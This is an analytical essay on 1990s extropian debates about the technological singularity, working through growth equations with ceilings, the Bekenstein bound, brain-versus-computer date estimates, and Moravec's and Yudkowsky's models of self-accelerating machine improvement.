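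Sandberg reviews a model of city growth that contains both surges and collapse. In the model, wealth and innovation rise more than in proportion to a city's population, with an exponent β above 1, so growth heads for infinity. But the city runs short of resources first, then shrinks and collapses. An innovation that lifts the resource limit can prevent this, but growth then heads for infinity again and the city needs another innovation. The time between crises is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the city's size at the start of the cycle. If β is 1.2, a city 32 times as large has half as long to find its next innovation.

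If one day the innovation doesn't arrive in time, progress will have a fastest moment, probably shortly before the collapse, but the speed of light and Planck's constant won't have caused it. If the survivors later rebuild and overtake their ancestors, the fastest moment moves to a later date.

So the FAQ's conclusion could hold even if its reasons are false, and could fail even if infinite progress is impossible. The argument also does not justify the word "singular". Anything that rises and later falls for good has a peak, as the number of horses in London did, and the day of the peak may be an ordinary one.

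### A growth equation with a ceiling

Feedback and a ceiling fit into one equation:

X' = gX^φ(1 − X/K)

The factor gX^φ represents the feedback. The factor 1 − X/K is the share of possible technology that people have not yet developed. This share falls from nearly 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling K. With φ = 1, the equation gives the logistic curve.

The rate of progress is highest where it stops rising with X. Differentiating the right-hand side with respect to X gives

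gX^(φ−1)[φ − (φ+1)X/K]

For φ above 0, the bracket is positive at low levels and negative at high ones. It passes through zero at

X = φK/(φ+1)

and progress is fastest at that level. The growth rate, X'/X, is gX^(φ−1)(1 − X/K), and the same procedure shows that it peaks at

X = (φ−1)K/φ

This second peak exists only for φ above 1. At φ = 1 or below, the growth rate falls from the start.

With φ = 2, K = 100, g = 0.02 and a starting technology level of 1, the growth rate peaks at 50% a year after about 51 years, when the level is 50 and rising by 25 units a year. Progress is fastest seven months later, at 29.6 units a year, when the level is 67 and the growth rate has already dropped to 44%, so judging by the growth rate would put the fastest moment too early.

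Stronger feedback pushes both peaks towards the ceiling. With φ = 9, progress is fastest at 90% of the ceiling, and almost all the slowdown happens in the last tenth. Horgan's suggestion that science might advance fastest just before it reaches its limits therefore reasonably describes a world with very strong feedback.

### How near and how sharp

The equation always produces one peak if φ is above 0 and the starting level is low enough, but the exponent makes an enormous difference to when it comes and how long it lasts. In every row below, the level starts at 1 and g is 0.02. The last column shows how long the rate of progress stays above half its highest value when the ceiling is 100:

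| φ | Peak at | Wait if K = 100 | Wait if K = 1,000 | Wait if K = 1 million | Time above half the peak rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ½ | K/3 | 558 years | 1,980 years | 65,700 years | 1,190 years |
| 1 | K/2 | 230 years | 345 years | 691 years | 176 years |
| 2 | 2K/3 | 52 years | 50 years | 50 years | 2½ years |

All these curves begin with growth of about 2% a year, but their peaks are anywhere from half a century to many thousands of years away.

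With φ = 2, the height of the ceiling hardly affects the date of the peak. A higher ceiling brings the peak forward slightly, because it slows growth less on the way up, but its main effect is to raise the peak speed. With a ceiling of a million, progress peaks at about 3 billion units a year, roughly 150 billion times the starting rate. With φ = 1, each doubling of the ceiling postpones the peak by about 35 years. The FAQ doesn't specify φ or K, though K is presumably very large if the relevant limits are the constants of physics.

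The peak may also be too flat for anyone to notice, though with φ = 2 it would be hard to miss. In the logistic case with these numbers, the rate of progress stays within 1% of its maximum for about twenty years. No measure of technology is accurate enough to identify the fastest year in that period, and people would learn only long afterwards that it had passed.

Progress may already have passed its fastest point, at least in some fields. Sandberg cites an estimate by D. J. LePoire, who divided the history of physics into subfields and found that each followed a roughly logistic curve. Assuming that physics as a whole does too, LePoire put the midpoint, where progress is fastest, at 1925. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, since any logistic curve has a midpoint. Still, it shows how the FAQ's singularity could already have happened.

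Different measures can also peak at different times. Hal Finney, a regular on the extropians' list, suggested in a debate (Finney and Hanson 1998) that economic growth might be the wrong measure of progress, because new ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would press ahead while others hung back, which Finney called "social shear". Invention could then be fastest decades before most people's lives changed fastest, and step 5 doesn't specify which of the two counts as technological progress.

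### The date of 2035

In the FAQ's other answer, the most common guess for the "near edge" of the singularity is about 2035. According to Krieger and colleagues, the strongest argument for the timing is the trend in computers. The calculation compares a brain with the computers that one could buy for the cost of hiring an engineer:

- A brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and a peak firing rate of 1,000 times a second. Multiplied together, these give 10^17 bits a second.
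- A 64-bit chip running at 300 MHz handles 1.9 × 10^10 bits a second.
- An engineer costs as much as about 100 complete PCs, which together handle about 2 × 10^12 bits a second.
- The brain is therefore ahead by a factor of 50,000.

Computing power for a given price had doubled about every two years since ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s. Sixteen doublings multiply it by about 65,000, slightly more than needed to close the gap. They take 32 years, which, counting from 1998, gives 2030. Without rounding up to a whole number of doublings, the gap takes 15.6 doublings, or 31 years, and closes in 2029.

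The FAQ's figures do not produce 2035. That date would require 37 years of progress, or 18.5 doublings, which means a starting gap of about 370,000-fold. More likely, 2035 was already in circulation and the calculation seemed close enough. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, More also gives "around 2035" as a date that people sometimes estimated for the prediction horizon.

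Five or six years is a small discrepancy compared with the effect of the assumptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison between brains and computers. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took processor speed to double every eighteen months, and noted that the latest data suggested as little as twelve. Putting his doubling times into the FAQ's calculation, or changing how it counts, gives these dates:

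| Change to the calculation | Gap | Gap closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50,000 | 2029 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 50,000 | 2021 |
| Doubling every 12 months | 50,000 | 2014 |
| Synapses average 10 signals a second, not 1,000 | 500 | 2016 |
| A chip's 64-bit step counts as one signal, not 64 | 3.3 million | 2041 |

The last two changes concern how to express a brain signal in a computer's terms. The FAQ assumes that every synapse always fires at the brain's peak rate, which makes the brain look more powerful. It also counts each bit of a 64-bit step as one signal at a synapse, which makes the chip look more powerful. The two assumptions partly cancel out, which may be why the result looks so reasonable.

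Using an engineer's cost as the yardstick is one of the better ideas in the calculation. *RE: Whats in store for 2008?*, a list message from early 2001, argues that the important date is when computing becomes cheaper than an engineer, because an employer can then replace the engineer at no extra cost, "given the right software". The date when a network with the raw power of a brain first becomes possible means little, since someone with enough money could have built one in the 1950s. The FAQ's calculation leaves out the condition about software, which Vinge later thought might be the whole difficulty.

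The FAQ predicts that when the gap closes, the total brainpower of people and computers will "begin to take a rapid jump upward". That would not be its singularity, even with the software. The speed of the jump depends on how much people spend on computers. Suppose that in 2030 the world spends a hundredth as much on thinking machines as it does on human thinkers. Machines would then add 1% to its total brainpower. If spending stays level and prices keep halving every two years, machines would match the human total in about 2043. The calculation therefore estimates when progress will begin to speed up, and "near edge" is a fair name for that. It cannot give a date of fastest progress because it includes no ceiling.

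In the 1998 debate, Finney and the economist Robin Hanson discussed the claim that faster processors mean faster progress. One objection was that processors had already become much faster without speeding up progress. The FAQ's calculation offers an explanation, since it implies that in 1998, PCs costing as much as an engineer had only one 50,000th of a brain's computing power, far too little to noticeably affect the world's rate of invention. This also makes the calculation hard to test. Even two years before computers costing as much as an engineer match a brain, they would have only half its computing power, and spending on computers might still be too small for anyone to see an effect.

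The FAQ's second answer also mentions two routes that need no artificial minds. Some people expected nanotechnology to bring the singularity, and K. Eric Drexler, its best-known advocate, reportedly expected it well before 2035. The other route is a machine that can build copies of itself, so that a finite investment yields exponentially growing output. According to the FAQ, even machines that did 99% of the work of copying themselves would have dramatic economic effects. A given workforce could build about a hundred times as many machines, but the number of workers would still limit output. If the machines did the last 1% too, that limit would disappear, and growth would follow the φ = 1 curve until materials or energy ran short. The machines would need no more ability to invent than a bacterium has.

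Some list members treated dates like 2035 with some irony. In October 1997, Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, defended a date of 2008 using what he called his oddest method yet. He estimated that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, or one year earlier for each year that passed. If that continued, the expected date would match the current date in 2008. Finney replied that in his experience the singularity always stayed about 20 to 30 years away, and he asked for evidence of the 1980 forecast.

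## The extropians' debate on asymptotes and limits

In October 1997, while Finney and Yudkowsky were arguing about the date of the singularity, other members of the extropians' list were debating the shape of the curve of progress. Ramez Naam had asked where progress would begin to "level off", given the constraints of physics. When another member objected, Naam explained that he had only meant that growth would be slower than hyperbolic, and so would have no vertical asymptote. Sandberg replied to Naam that it was "fairly obvious" that technology cannot have a vertical asymptote. He cited the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information fits into a sphere of a given size and energy.

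The two men agreed on much less than the FAQ's argument requires, because even endless exponential growth "levels off" in Naam's sense, and such growth never reaches a fastest rate.

The misunderstanding began when Dan Clemmensen wrote that he used the word "singularity" only in deference to Vinge, because the simplest equations for his predictions had no mathematical singularity in them. Naam (1997), in *Constraints on the "singularity"*, approved of this and added that a projection of computing power might show a vertical asymptote even though constraints on the underlying process would flatten the real curve. Someone, almost certainly Clemmensen, replied that a lack of singularities in the equations gave "no reason to postulate a flattening". His rough model was an exponential, and his next approximation was an exponential whose growth rate rose in steps.

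Whether Clemmensen's second curve has an asymptote depends on what triggers the steps. Suppose growth starts at 2% a year and the rate doubles at each step. If a step comes every ten years, the level multiplies by about 10^89 in a century but is still finite at every date. If a step comes whenever the level doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the curve reaches infinity after about 70 years.

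### What the Bekenstein bound excludes

Jacob Bekenstein, a physicist, published the bound in 1981. A system with radius R and total energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits of information, where c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. An object stores information by being in one of many distinguishable states, and each extra bit doubles the number of states it needs. A limited amount of energy in a limited space allows only a finite number of them. Mass counts as energy here (E = mc²), so one kilogram within a radius of one metre can hold 2.6 × 10^43 bits. This agrees with the figure of about 10^43 that Sandberg gave in 2010.

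A limit on information also limits technology, if technology consists of designs that must be stored. With n bits there are only 2^n possible designs, and by any given measure at least one of them is the best. A civilisation can raise the limit by spreading out, but it will have reached only a finite volume by any finite date. So nothing becomes infinite at a finite date, which is all Sandberg's reply to Naam required. In a fixed region, the bound also rules out endless growth of any kind, including exponential growth.

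The bound still leaves room for an enormous rise. If a one-kilogram device, a metre in radius, started with 10^10 bits of storage, about as much as a hard disk of the mid-1990s, and doubled its capacity every two years, it would reach the bound in 222 years. If its capacity instead followed the hyperbolic curve for φ = 2, starting from growth of 2% a year, it would reach the bound less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a second before the asymptote at year 50. In practice the speed of light would limit growth sooner. Once capacity had risen about 5 × 10^17-fold, the time left before the asymptote would be shorter than the time light takes to cross a metre.

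Clark (1997), in *Constraints on the Singularity*, called the speed of light "not very constraining", because the fastest signals in a brain travel at only about 100 metres a second and light is three million times faster. Clark imagined a mind a billion times faster than a human one, for which a second would be like 30 years. Signals at light speed would account for a factor of three million, and the remaining factor of about 300 would have to come from making the parts smaller. Chalmers (2016), a philosopher, said more generally that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but that both might still rise to the physical limits, and that human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

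Sandberg had used the same bound on the list in November 1996, when he defended Malthus's argument that growth must outrun its resources. Malthus might be "an entropic bastard", Sandberg wrote, but his argument was valid. Exponential growth of anything is possible only in the "short" term, which could be very long, and after that the cube-of-time limit applies. (For the whole civilisation as a single object, the formula would allow growth with the fourth power of time, since radius and energy both increase. Sandberg's cube fits a civilisation that keeps its information in separate objects of limited size.)

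In September 1997 Sandberg applied these limits to technology as a whole. Another member had argued that each technology has its own S-curve, and that an augmented intelligence could always start a new one. Sandberg answered that the laws of physics set a very high ceiling on all the curves combined, but he didn't think this ceiling applied to culture or information. If he was right, technology has a time of fastest progress, but information might not, since it could grow with the cube of time. Felix Ungman objected that Sandberg was then talking only about *physical* technology. The FAQ's definition has the same ambiguity, since it doesn't specify whether a better theory or better software counts as technological progress.

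### A sharp corner and a challenge

Sandberg also told Naam that, at a constant rate of development, the curve would approach its ceiling as a symmetrical S. A few centuries of fast development would give way to millennia of ever slower development, and then to millions of years of stasis. But if Vinge was right, development would speed itself up until it suddenly hit physical limits, so the curve would rise faster than an exponential and then turn horizontal.

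This is the extreme case of the growth equation with a ceiling, with progress fastest immediately before it stops. A curve with a sharp corner gives no warning of the stop, unlike a logistic curve, where a careful observer might take the falling growth rate as one.

Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a ceiling. He issued a "Continuing Challenge" to anyone who proposed physical constraints on superintelligent beings, promising to shoot down every constraint they proposed. Sandberg replied that the arguments had to rely on known physics, or on extrapolations from it that were labeled as such, because otherwise Yudkowsky could always win by invoking "unobtainium" or a pink unicorn force.

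Yudkowsky proposed using negative matter to get around the limit on computing power in a given volume. Combined with ordinary matter, it would have no net mass, so any amount of computing material could fit. Sandberg replied that negative matter would have negative energy, and that empty space would decay into it if such states existed. Yudkowsky also thought the universe's total computing power was infinite, because physical processes use real numbers, which have endless digits. Sandberg answered that quantum mechanics does not seem to allow arbitrary precision. Finally, Yudkowsky considered the speed of light arbitrary under general relativity. Sandberg pointed out that it is constant locally, and that there was no reason to think people live in one of the odd universes that contain shortcuts.

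Sandberg had the stronger argument on the physics. Yudkowsky fell back on the claim, which Naam quoted in a later reply, that known laws made the limits practical, not theoretical, and that a superintelligence might find practical what people do not. Sandberg had complained that every argument he had seen against a flattening relied on such unknown abilities, and he was right that they aren't evidence. Naam, on the other side, never claimed that the limits were unbreakable. "They may exist. They may not," he wrote, less than a minute after Sandberg sent the message about the Bekenstein bound.

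Practical limits are enough to slow progress, but they can later be overcome, as in Naam's surges, and progress can then become faster than ever. The extropians' idea that progress peaks only once therefore depends more on hard limits than a simple forecast of slower progress does.

### Transcension, Inflexion Point and Wall

Sandberg's message about the bound ended with a link to a small essay he had written on the limitations of the singularity idea. *The Singularity*, his page of links, lists it as "The Limitations of the Singularity". The Australian writer Damien Broderick probably drew on this essay in 1998, when he relayed three versions of the singularity that Sandberg had distinguished:

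- **Transcension:** people augment themselves, or upload their minds into computers, and become something completely different and unknowable.
- **Inflexion Point:** the huge S-curve of progress tips over and progress begins to slow.
- **Wall, or Prediction Horizon:** Vinge's meaning, in which events become too strange to predict.

The Inflexion Point is another name for the FAQ's singularity. Sandberg thought Transcension was the most dangerous of the three because it was the most overwhelming. Discussions of it often ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a believer might end one with "It is the Will of God". The idea also made people feel helpless. The Wall has a similar effect on discussion, though Broderick attributed the Wall to present ignorance, not to any change in the laws of the world.

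In the 1997 thread, Naam doubted that there was a wall. He preferred "event fog", in which the future gets harder to predict the further ahead one looks, and he objected to the word "singularity" for that reason. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would be so deep in the fog after a few rounds of self-improvement that the gradual loss of predictability would make no difference. Neither metaphor implies that progress slows down, and an inflexion point could lie inside the fog or well before it.

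### The 1998 symposium

In 1998, for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week argument followed on the extropians' list in September. I. J. Good and Gunther Stent were invited but did not contribute.

Nick Bostrom's comment separated three claims: *verticality*, that technological progress becomes extremely fast; *superintelligence*, that minds far beyond the human level will exist; and *unpredictability*, that people beforehand cannot know what follows. He thought Vinge believed all three. If the first two were true and the third false, Bostrom wrote, whether a singularity had occurred would be a purely verbal question. He suspected that the third was false. For example, he expected a superintelligence to start a spherical wave of colonisation at a substantial fraction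 of the speed of light, which is a forecast about the late part of the curve, when only expansion is left.

Verticality is the closest of Bostrom's claims to the FAQ's definition, but it doesn't require progress to slow down afterward. Both a steep S-curve and an exponential that never levels off can satisfy it. Vinge replied that verticality was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

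Another contributor, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, claimed that "a simple resistive term" could make any singularity non-singular. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so failures and glitches hold progress back. Mathematically, his claim holds only if resistance catches up with the feedback as the level rises. For example, the hyperbolic curve X' = 0.02X², with a starting level of 1, has an asymptote at year 50. If resistance removes 1% of the level each year, so that X' = 0.02X² − 0.01X, the asymptote only moves to year 69. If resistance grows with the cube of the level, as in X' = 0.02X² − 0.0002X³, the asymptote disappears and the curve flattens out at 100.

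Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that machines would reach human intelligence and that progress would accelerate more than people were used to. But he doubted that such machines would quickly produce far better minds, and Hanson also had doubts about that step. More argued that even a superintelligence would need money and cooperation, and would have to work at the pace of slower organisations, run experiments and wait for the results. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved.

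These are good reasons to expect a gentler curve, but none of them sets an upper limit on progress. More described the surge only as a rise, although the word suggests a wave that also passes. By his 2002 conversation with Kurzweil, More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, had stopped contrasting the surge with the singularity and counted it as one of three definitions of the word, along with the prediction horizon and a takeover by runaway AI. The FAQ's definition was not among them. In a surge, he explained, the rate of change "need not remotely approach infinity", and progress continues to accelerate.

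Peter McCluskey was the contributor closest to the FAQ. He thought the idea of a singularity was useful because it jolted people out of expecting progress in a straight line and towards expecting something more like an S-curve. But he thought the word's mathematical overtones encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a square wave, in which the world jumps from one level to another at once. He suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead. Vinge liked "the transcendence", although he saw that it had religious associations. Both names were an odd choice for avoiding apocalyptic thinking, given Sandberg's complaint about the Transcension.

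Alexander Chislenko offered a reason to distrust any claim about a coming explosion. He wrote that people pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak, because it is the hottest trend of the day, and all of history then looks like preparation for it. Forecasters had watched population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and were now watching computer memory and speed. Chislenko also recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

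The bias can be large. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and early growth of nearly 10% a year rises fastest at level 50, when it is growing by 5% a year. Projecting that 5% forward for twenty years gives a level of about 136, but the true level is 88. Vinge accepted Chislenko's point but thought computing deserved more attention than the earlier favourites because it might lead to superhuman intelligence. That is a good reason to watch computing, but it does not show that computing will keep growing.

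### Progress by whose clock?

In July 2001 Brent Allsop, another list member, distinguished a true singularity, in which progress becomes infinite before a fixed date, from any slower growth. He wrote that even if the rate of progress, the rate at which that rate rises, and so on all increased forever, people would never reach the infinite. He also noted that progress might have an asymptote in calendar time but not in experienced time. If minds speed up as technology improves, the last moments before the asymptote could contain endless years of thought, and growth measured in years of experience might be only exponential.

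A small calculation supports this. Suppose progress follows the curve X' = gX² and minds run X times as fast as at the start. Each calendar year then contains X years of experience, so progress per year of experience is gX, which is ordinary exponential growth. The curve reaches its asymptote after 50 calendar years, but the people living through it would experience infinitely many years before then.

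If progress has a ceiling, the time of fastest progress depends on whether progress is measured per calendar year or per year of experience. For these minds, progress per year of experience equals the growth rate, X'/X. In the earlier example with K = 100, the growth rate peaks seven months before progress per calendar year does, but minds that keep up would experience those months as about 35 years. The FAQ presumably refers to calendar years. Its physical argument for a peak would work with either measure, but the two peaks would come at different times.

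### Nine definitions and three schools

Sandberg's 2010 overview lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", labelled A to I. The right-hand column below compares what each definition requires of the rate of progress:

| Type | Meaning | Rate of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Accelerating change | exponential or faster growth of technology | rises |
| B. Self-improving technology | better technology speeds up the next improvement | rises |
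| C. Intelligence explosion | smarter systems make themselves smarter still | rises steeply |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | minds smarter than humans appear | open |
| E. Prediction horizon | the future becomes impossible to predict | open |
| F. Phase transition | a new form of organisation takes over | open |
| G. Complexity disaster | growing interconnection ends in a crisis | rises, then changes course |
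| H. Inflexion point | growth follows a logistic curve and begins to slow | rises, then falls |
| I. Infinite progress | progress becomes infinite at a finite date | infinite |

Type H, the meaning used in the FAQ, is the only one that requires progress to slow down. Sandberg also credits it to Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies S-curves, and *Models of singularity* (2011), a later version of the list, credits only Modis. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) used the S-curve, the basis of the extropians' definition, to argue that no singularity would happen.

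Sandberg's three main groups of meanings leave out the fastest moment. He traces them to Bostrom in 1998 and to a discussion by Yudkowsky in 2007. LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, describes his version as having three schools. The Accelerating Change school, with Kurzweil as its example, projects exponential trends forward. The Event Horizon school follows Vinge, and the Intelligence Explosion school follows Good. None of these schools expects a fastest moment. Sandberg's own three versions from the 1990s had included a fastest moment, but the later classification grew out of Bostrom's three claims.

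### Why the fastest moment lost ground

Hanson's symposium is part of the explanation. He found that people who talked about the singularity all expected big, fast change but disagreed about what it was, so discussions broke up before anyone had properly examined a single view. He therefore focused the debate on the views of Vinge, the person most associated with the word. Yudkowsky protested that he was interested in "*Earth's* Singularity", not Vinge's. Vinge (1998) narrowed the subject further in *Singularity*, reducing his point to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible within years, and that it would bring progress less understandable than any before. Neither claim concerned a peak in the rate of progress.

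Sandberg did more than anyone to keep the inflexion point under discussion on the lists, but he did not favour it himself. Sandberg (1998) complained in December that everybody seemed to have their own definition, and that the supposed impossibility of prediction had "tainted our discussions". He preferred to see the singularity as a process in which technology, knowledge and human development reinforce one another. This view includes the first half of the FAQ's argument but not the second. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) later republished eight of the thirteen symposium comments, but not McCluskey's.

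Nobody in these exchanges argued that the FAQ's definition was mistaken, so any further explanation is inference. Many extropians may not have believed in the ceiling. In May 2001 a member whom Sandberg quoted was still asking whether the singularity had an S shape, and remarked that many of those who had thought about it longest appeared to believe there was no upper limit. The definition also had no well-known advocate. It was an unsigned paragraph, while Vinge had presented his version in novels and a NASA talk.

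The better explanation is probably that the limits were so distant. With limits as far off as the Bekenstein bound, superhuman minds could arrive long before progress was fastest. The people arguing on the list wanted to know whether they would survive that arrival, and knowing when progress would be fastest would not have told them.

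## Equations for minds that speed up their own improvement

Good gave no figure for how much better each new machine would be or how long its design would take. Yudkowsky supplied both in the essay "Staring into the Singularity". He told the extropians' list about it in November 1996, in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), and summed up its advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

The argument opens with the familiar observation that computing speed doubles every two years, which really means every two years of *work* by the people who design computers. If the designers are themselves computers, it means every two years of work as they experience it. Once they run twice as fast, they get through two years of work in one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and the waiting times add up like this:

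2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each term covers half the remaining distance to 4. After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about a day and a half remains.

Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted this passage on her blog, along with Yudkowsky's estimate that computers would match the brain's processing power in 2021. (The essay was revised several times, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, still opens with the same question about doubling times, so the 2021 date may have been added after the original version.) Four more years would have put the singularity in 2025. The forecast reminded Papworth of a joke prediction that Elvis impersonators would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The comparison is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky described a mechanism by which growth would speed itself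 up, and Elvis impersonators have no such mechanism. His forecast depends on whether the mechanism's assumptions hold.

The four-year figure depends on the machines getting faster hardware only at the end of each doubling. If they upgrade continuously, the same assumptions give about 2.9 years. In both cases growth is hyperbolic, with φ = 2 in the equation X' = gX^φ.

A more important assumption is that all the work speeds up. In 1998 More objected that even a very fast mind has to wait for experiments. Suppose that three months of every doubling are spent building factories and testing chips, however fast the minds become. The doublings then take 24 months, 13.5 months, 8.25 months and so on, but never less than three. Ten of them take six years instead of four. Growth approaches an exponential rate, with speed rising sixteenfold every year, but speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite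 time.

### Moravec's equations

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) treated world knowledge, W, and computer speed, V, as separate quantities, with units chosen so that no constants appear. In his first model, each *addition* to knowledge *multiplies* speed, so V = e^W. He was thinking of independent inventions. A better sorting algorithm might halve the computation a job needs, a simpler processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a new type of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, the three would make a computer eight times as powerful.

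The shape of the curve then depends on who produces the knowledge, and on how much speed it buys:

| Who adds to knowledge | Speed from knowledge | Speed over time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People only: W' = 1 | V = e^W | e^t, an ordinary Moore's law |
| Computers only: W' = V | V = e^W | −1/t, infinite at t = 0 |
| Both: W' = 1 + V | V = e^W | 1/(e^(−t) − 1), infinite at t = 0 |
| Both: W' = 1 + V | V = W² | tan²t, infinite at t = π/2 |
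| Both: W' = 1 + V | V = W | exponential |

With V = e^W, speed changes at the rate V' = V × W'. If only computers do research, this becomes V' = V², the continuous version of Yudkowsky's series. If people keep working too, it becomes V' = V + V². Growth is then exponential while V is small and the first term dominates, and becomes hyperbolic once V is large enough for the second term to dominate. Moravec considered this mixed case the most realistic of the three that use V = e^W.

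It is easier to see what the mixed case implies with a real timescale. Suppose that people working alone double computing speed every two years:

| Computers' contribution to research | Doubling time at that moment | Time left to the asymptote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of people's | 1.98 years | 13.3 years |
| 10% of people's | 1.8 years | 6.9 years |
| equal to people's | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 times people's | 2.2 months | 3.3 months |
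| 100 times people's | 7 days | 10 days |

Thirteen years before the end, the doubling time has shortened by about a week. Nobody could detect that in real data on computer prices, so a steady Moore's law is weak evidence against this model while computers do little of the research.

Moravec thought V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. A new sorting algorithm, for example, replaces the old one instead of multiplying its benefit. Searching a growing store of knowledge may also take more and more computation. He tried weaker versions, such as V = e^√W, and was surprised to find that they still produced a singularity. It disappeared only when he weakened the assumption to V = W.

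The outcome depends on the total time needed to gain all further units of knowledge. If we ignore the human contribution, a computer with speed V takes 1/V years to gain each unit. If V equals W, the amount of knowledge, the units take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on. The sum of that series grows without limit, so knowledge is finite at every date. If V = W², the units take 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on, and infinitely many of them take only about 1.64 years in total. Moravec gave a plausible reason for the square, which is that each computer's power and the number of computers might both grow in proportion to knowledge.

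In 1999 he couldn't solve the cases between V = W and V = W², and joked that "non-computably rapid growth" must appear just before the singularity does. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, settled the matter. He wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n and started the level at 1:

x' = x^((n+1)/n), which gives x = (n/(n − t))^n

This becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 means n = 1, and an exponent of 1.1 means n = 10. The asymptote moves further away as the exponent approaches 1, but disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

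If growth starts at 2% a year, an exponent of 1.1 puts the asymptote 500 years away, compared with 50 years for an exponent of 2. After a century with an exponent of 1.1, the level has risen 9.3-fold, while pure exponential growth would have raised it 7.4-fold. A historian with only rough estimates for that century would struggle to tell the two curves apart.

Moravec also found growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. The equation x' = x(1 + log x) has the solution x = e^(e^t − 1), a *double exponential*. Starting from the same 2% growth rate, the level rises by a factor of about 600 after a century and about 2 × 10^23 after two. If the bracketed term is squared, x again becomes infinite in a finite time. Multiplying instead by further logarithms, each growing more slowly than the last, gives faster and faster curves that still stay finite.

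There is no sharp line between exponential growth and an explosion. The extropians' dispute over whether progress has a vertical asymptote mattered less than it seemed, because a double exponential would hit any physical limit almost as abruptly as a hyperbola. None of Moravec's equations has a time of fastest progress, though, because none includes anything that slows growth.

The equations also don't include a way to measure knowledge, W. A unit is in effect whatever improves computers by a fixed factor, and Moravec set the human contribution at a steady one unit per unit of time because that reproduces Moore's law. This leaves open whether each new unit takes more effort than the last.

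### Hanson on easy improvements

Hanson had raised that problem in his comment for the 1998 symposium. He said people often imagine the explosion as a single engineer repeatedly making itself 1% smarter, with each gain shortening the time the next one takes. If the task stays equally hard, the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. (If the first 1% takes a week, the whole series takes 101 weeks.) But an engineer who starts with the easiest improvements will find the later ones harder.

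Hanson gave several examples. Students get smarter as they learn, and even learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers improve with practice, but more slowly over time, following a power law. If productivity rises with the cube root of time on the job, a worker who doubles it between month 1 and month 8 needs until month 64 to double it again. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up because, Hanson wrote, "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

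The school and factory examples show that the easiest gains often come first, but they are not close analogies for a machine that could rewrite its own program, because a student can't redesign the brain that does the learning. Moore's law is a much better example because engineers use chips to design chips. Even so, Moravec's mixed equation fits Moore's law equally well, provided that computers were still doing only about one percent of the thinking.

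Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about fast self-improvement again in late 2008. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay from that debate, Yudkowsky asked how much progress would slow down if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. He admitted that he didn't know, but thought anyone who expected progress to fall back to its 1998 pace would be "way off base". If he was right, the engineers' own brains were still doing most of the work of improving chips in 2008, and we can learn little from the history of Moore's law up to then about what happens when machines do that work.

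Hanson also objected, as an economist, that faster or smarter thinking might not cause an explosion, because an explosion requires the growth rate itself to keep rising. Such thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, and a one-time cut in cost brings a one-time jump in output. If an economy growing at 3% a year gets a tenth richer because calculation has become cheaper, it stays a tenth richer than it would otherwise have been, but its growth rate can go straight back to 3%.

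In the list discussion that followed, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) came close to identifying where the two sides differed. Hanson was willing to suppose that total computing power drives progress and would keep growing at its current rate even when computers dominated the economy. He calculated that the economy might then double every two years, but he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Yudkowsky also started with a doubling time of two years, but he held it fixed in time as the machines experience it, while Hanson held it fixed in calendar time. Hanson's assumption makes sense if each doubling gets harder as fast as the researchers speed up, and Yudkowsky's makes sense if doublings don't get harder at all.

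### When each doubling is harder than the last

One number can cover both assumptions and everything in between. Suppose each generation of machines thinks twice as fast as the one before, but faces a design task that is k times harder. The time per generation is then multiplied by k/2. If the first doubling takes two years:

| k | First four doublings, in years | Ten doublings take | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
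| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years | infinite after 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | exponential growth |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 years | doublings take ever longer |

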